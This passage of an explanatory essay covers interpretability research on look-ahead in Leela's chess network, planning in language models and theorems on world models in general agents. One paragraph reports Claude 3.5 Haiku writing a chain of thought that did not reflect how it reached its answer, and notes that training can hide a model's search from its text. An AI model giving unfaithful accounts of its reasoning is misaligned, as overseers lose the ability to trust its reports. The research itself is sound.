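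In many puzzles, an earlier layer ranked the winning move first but the full network played a different move. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles". They searched puzzles of the kind Jenner and colleagues had used, where look-ahead should matter, and kept only those in which the network could play the rest of the winning line once given the first move. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. In 63% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning move stayed first until the last stage of calculation in the final layer.

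Sandmann and colleagues repeated the tests for look-ahead on the forgotten puzzles to check whether the earlier layers had found the winning moves by luck or by a shallow rule of thumb. The look-ahead was working, but something else was overriding it. Patching again showed that the third move's square mattered. Cutting the connection from the third move's square to the first again made the winning move less likely, and in 62% of puzzles this had a larger effect than cutting all 4,095 other connections in the same attention head. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

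In 87% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line involves a sacrifice, and the discarded first move is usually a check or a capture. In 68% of these puzzles, the network plays a quiet move instead. Yet the part of the network that estimates who is winning rates the position after the discarded move higher in 97% of cases.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers had learned a general preference for safe play. They tested this with formulas from an older chess program that score features such as king safety. For each layer, they calculated the average change in each score, weighted by the layer's probability for each move. Suppose a layer gives a probability of 0.3 to a quiet move that raises king safety by 10 and 0.7 to a sacrifice that lowers it by 20. The average change is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 20 = −11. If the next layer reverses the probabilities, the average is 0.7 × 10 −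 0.3 × 20 = +1. In Leela's network, the early and middle layers favour attacking the opponent, while the later ones give more and more weight to the safety of Leela's own king and to reducing the opponent's threats.

They then tested whether this preference causes the problem. They used ordinary games to work out which change to the activations would make the network respond less to the opponent's threats, and applied it just before the final layer. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had solved before. Random changes of the same size helped far less.

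This is good evidence that a preference for safety causes many of the failures, but that preference doesn't explain all of them. With the same change, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles in the broader set that no layer had solved before, so the change does more than stop the last layer from overriding earlier ones. Sacrifices work much more often in puzzles than in ordinary positions, so any change that made the network play more boldly might raise its score. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several versions of Leela, but tested the cause in only one and didn't trace exactly how the network implements the preference.

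Leela's policy network learns to predict which moves its search program will examine most. When the researchers ran the search from training on the forgotten puzzles, it devoted 93% of its effort to the winning move on average. So if these positions had come up in training, the training signal would have favoured the winning move instead of the network's mistake. The network seems to have learned a rule that works in most games, "avoid risky moves", and to apply it even where its own look-ahead favours the risky move.

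The rule resembles a habit, and Leela's single network seems to combine habit with look-ahead, as the brain does in Daw and colleagues' model. The habit is usually useful, and removing the final layer would be a poor repair because that layer adds about 600 rating points in ordinary play. With enough search, the complete program still finds the moves that the final layer drops, but it needs more search than it would using the second-last layer's suggestions.

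Leela can solve these puzzles but doesn't, and a small change inside the network is enough to switch it between failing and solving them. An observer would need to examine both its moves and its look-ahead mechanism to see this, because the moves alone would suggest that it can't solve the puzzles and the mechanism alone would suggest that it does.

### Do language models plan what they will write?

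A language model produces one token at a time, but it may compute later words in advance. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line ended with "starving rabbit". Before the model wrote the first word of that line, its activations contained features (patterns of activation that each correspond to a single concept) for "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended with "habit".

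Hanna and Ameisen turned this into a two-part definition. In forward planning, a representation of a future word causes the model to write that word later. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to write words that prepare for that word. A model completing "The capital of Texas" might have a feature for "Austin" that later makes it write "Austin". But it would write "is" next for any city, so this wouldn't count as backward planning.

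They tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which naturally ends with "an accountant". To choose "an" rather than "a", the model must already have settled on a word that starts with a vowel. The two smallest models always wrote "a", which is much more common in English. The models in between improved with size, and only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

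Removing the features for "accountant" and similar words made the models write "an" less often. Making these features five times stronger corrected many of the middle-sized models' mistakes. Neither change had much effect on sentences that needed "a". The models therefore seem to write "a" by default and need a plan only for "an". Look-ahead can override this default if it is strong enough, whereas in Leela's forgotten puzzles the default prevails.

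The models also had to finish sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the answer is "is 1". Models with fewer than 14 billion weights still wrote "there are 1 dog". They could work out the number, which they needed to plan ahead, but didn't use it in time to choose the right verb.

Planning a whole line of verse is harder. The largest Qwen-3 model produced an exact rhyme in about 60% of couplets. Changing its features for the rhyme at the end of the first line often changed the last word of the second, so there was some forward planning. To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen checked whether the words in between had also changed to suit the new rhyme. They removed the last word from the original second line and from the one written after the change. The model was about equally likely to produce the new rhyme after either version, so the earlier words hadn't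 been chosen to prepare for it.

Instead, the larger models seem to follow something like a rule. When the second line is nearly finished, features for "near the end of a line of poetry" become active. These cause the model to copy the rhyme sound from the end of the first line and produce a word that fits. In a small minority of couplets, the largest model did select a word early enough to lead up to it with a short phrase, such as "in the night".

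*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows that probes can be misleading on this question. In the largest models of three families, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, before the second line began. Ma and Rui then patched in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. Patching the line break changed the rhyme in up to 63% of cases in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Patching the last word of the first line did change the rhyme in those two models, so they still drew the rhyme from that word. The Gemma estimate comes from only five pairs of couplets and could plausibly be from 48% to 78%, but the contrast with the other two models is clear.

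The same model can plan on some tasks and improvise on others. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot couplet to the much smaller Gemma-2-2B. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and they found no sign that it had chosen "habit" before reaching the end. But it did plan in some programming tasks. When it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, it wrote a comma because it was going to add an instruction containing the number 1, which refers to the second element in this programming language. When the researchers suppressed the features for "1", the model closed the bracket instead and its program failed the test.

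These models are small compared with the leading ones of 2026, and planning increased with size in the Qwen-3 family, so larger models may plan considerably further. Hanna and Ameisen also suggest, without having tested it, that reinforcement learning creates more pressure to plan than pretraining does. During pretraining, a model that wrongly predicts "a" still receives the correct "an" before it has to predict "accountant", so its failure to plan doesn't hurt the next prediction. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own words.

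### Searching openly in text

A language model can also search in its chain of thought, and developers train reasoning models, largely by reinforcement learning, to write long chains of thought. The text records what the model has tried, so a network that plans only a word or two ahead can still carry out a long search.

A mathematical proof from 2026 shows that reinforcement learning can, in principle, teach a transformer to carry out depth-first search, which follows one possibility until it fails and then goes back to try the next. The proof does not show that any particular model has learned to do this.

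This kind of search is easier to observe than a search inside activations because anyone can read the text. But the text may leave out some of the calculation. Hanna and Ameisen mention that Lindsey and colleagues found cases where Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned its answer in advance and wrote a chain of thought that didn't reflect how it reached that answer.

Training can also hide the search. Sandmann and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning trains successful chains of thought back into the model. After enough training, the model might take the right step immediately, much as a Soar agent applies a rule that stores the result of an earlier search.

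### Must a capable agent contain a world model?

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that agents competent at a wide enough range of long tasks must have an internal model of the world. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued that intelligent behaviour doesn't require such a model, because an agent can react to the world itself.

The theorem applies to agents that receive a goal and act to achieve it. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as "fetch tube 12, then take it to the laboratory", or a choice between sequences. A goal's depth n is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The failure rate δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 achieves it at least 72% of the time.

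Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain situation leads to a certain result. Richens and colleagues showed that an observer can estimate P just from what the agent does when given different goals. The error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose the hospital lift arrives within a minute on half of all calls, so P = 0.5. A robot can handle goals with a depth of 51 and has a failure rate of 0.1. The largest possible error is

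√( 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / (50 × 0.9) ) = √(0.5 / 45) ≈ 0.11

The observer's estimate will therefore be between about 0.39 and 0.61. If the robot could handle a depth of 201, the limit would be about 0.05. A more capable agent must have a more accurate model in its policy.

The proof works by giving the agent goals with two alternatives. The observer might tell the robot to do one of these:

- Press the left button, then call the lift 50 times and have it arrive promptly at most 20 times.
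- Press the right button, then call the lift 50 times and have it arrive promptly more than 20 times.

The robot can't control how often the lift is prompt, so it does best by pressing the button for the more likely alternative, which here is the right-hand one. The observer then raises the number from 20 to 21, 22 and so on. A perfect robot switches to the left-hand button at 25, which gives an estimate of 25/50, or 0.5. A less competent robot may switch a little too early or too late, so the error depends on the failure rate.

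The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities never change. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and doesn't act at random. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's condition on the failure rate. The researchers could still recover a fairly accurate model of the environment from these agents, and the model's average error fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

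Cifuentes (2026) removed two of these assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. The result now also covers agents that see only part of their surroundings and agents that choose at random. For a randomising agent in a fully visible environment, the failure rate has to be below one half, and the limit on the error is looser. With goals of depth 2m + 1, it is

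√( 2P(1 − P)L / m ) + 2L / (3m) + 1/m

where L is the natural logarithm of 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ). In the lift example, a depth of 51 makes m equal to 25 and L about 0.81, so the limit is about 0.19 instead of 0.11. An agent can't avoid containing a world model by acting at random, but an observer recovers a less accurate one.

The theorem doesn't apply to agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action, which Richens and colleagues call myopic. They proved that even a perfect myopic agent's policy need not contain any information about these probabilities. The theorem also doesn't apply to an agent with a single narrow task. The hospital robot with five rules can't accept new goals, so it may work well without any information about how often the lift arrives promptly.

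Even a general agent may have little information about rare events. If P is 0.01 in the lift example, the limit on the error is about 0.02, twice the probability. The robot's policy could then be consistent with the event never happening.

The theorem proves that a general agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct a world model. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that this doesn't establish whether the agent uses the model to plan, so the theorem doesn't show that the agent searches. If a robot looked up every action in a complete table, an observer could work out the lift's reliability from the robot's choices of button, even though the robot would never calculate it.

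A robot that could handle many kinds of long tasks with the laboratory's scanner would have to contain information about what happens when it scans a tube twice. It would use this information to earn credits only if it also compared its options by the number of scans. The Sokoban agent learned to compare possible paths without anyone building a search program into it, so a designer can't assume that a trained robot will lack a search program just because none was built in.
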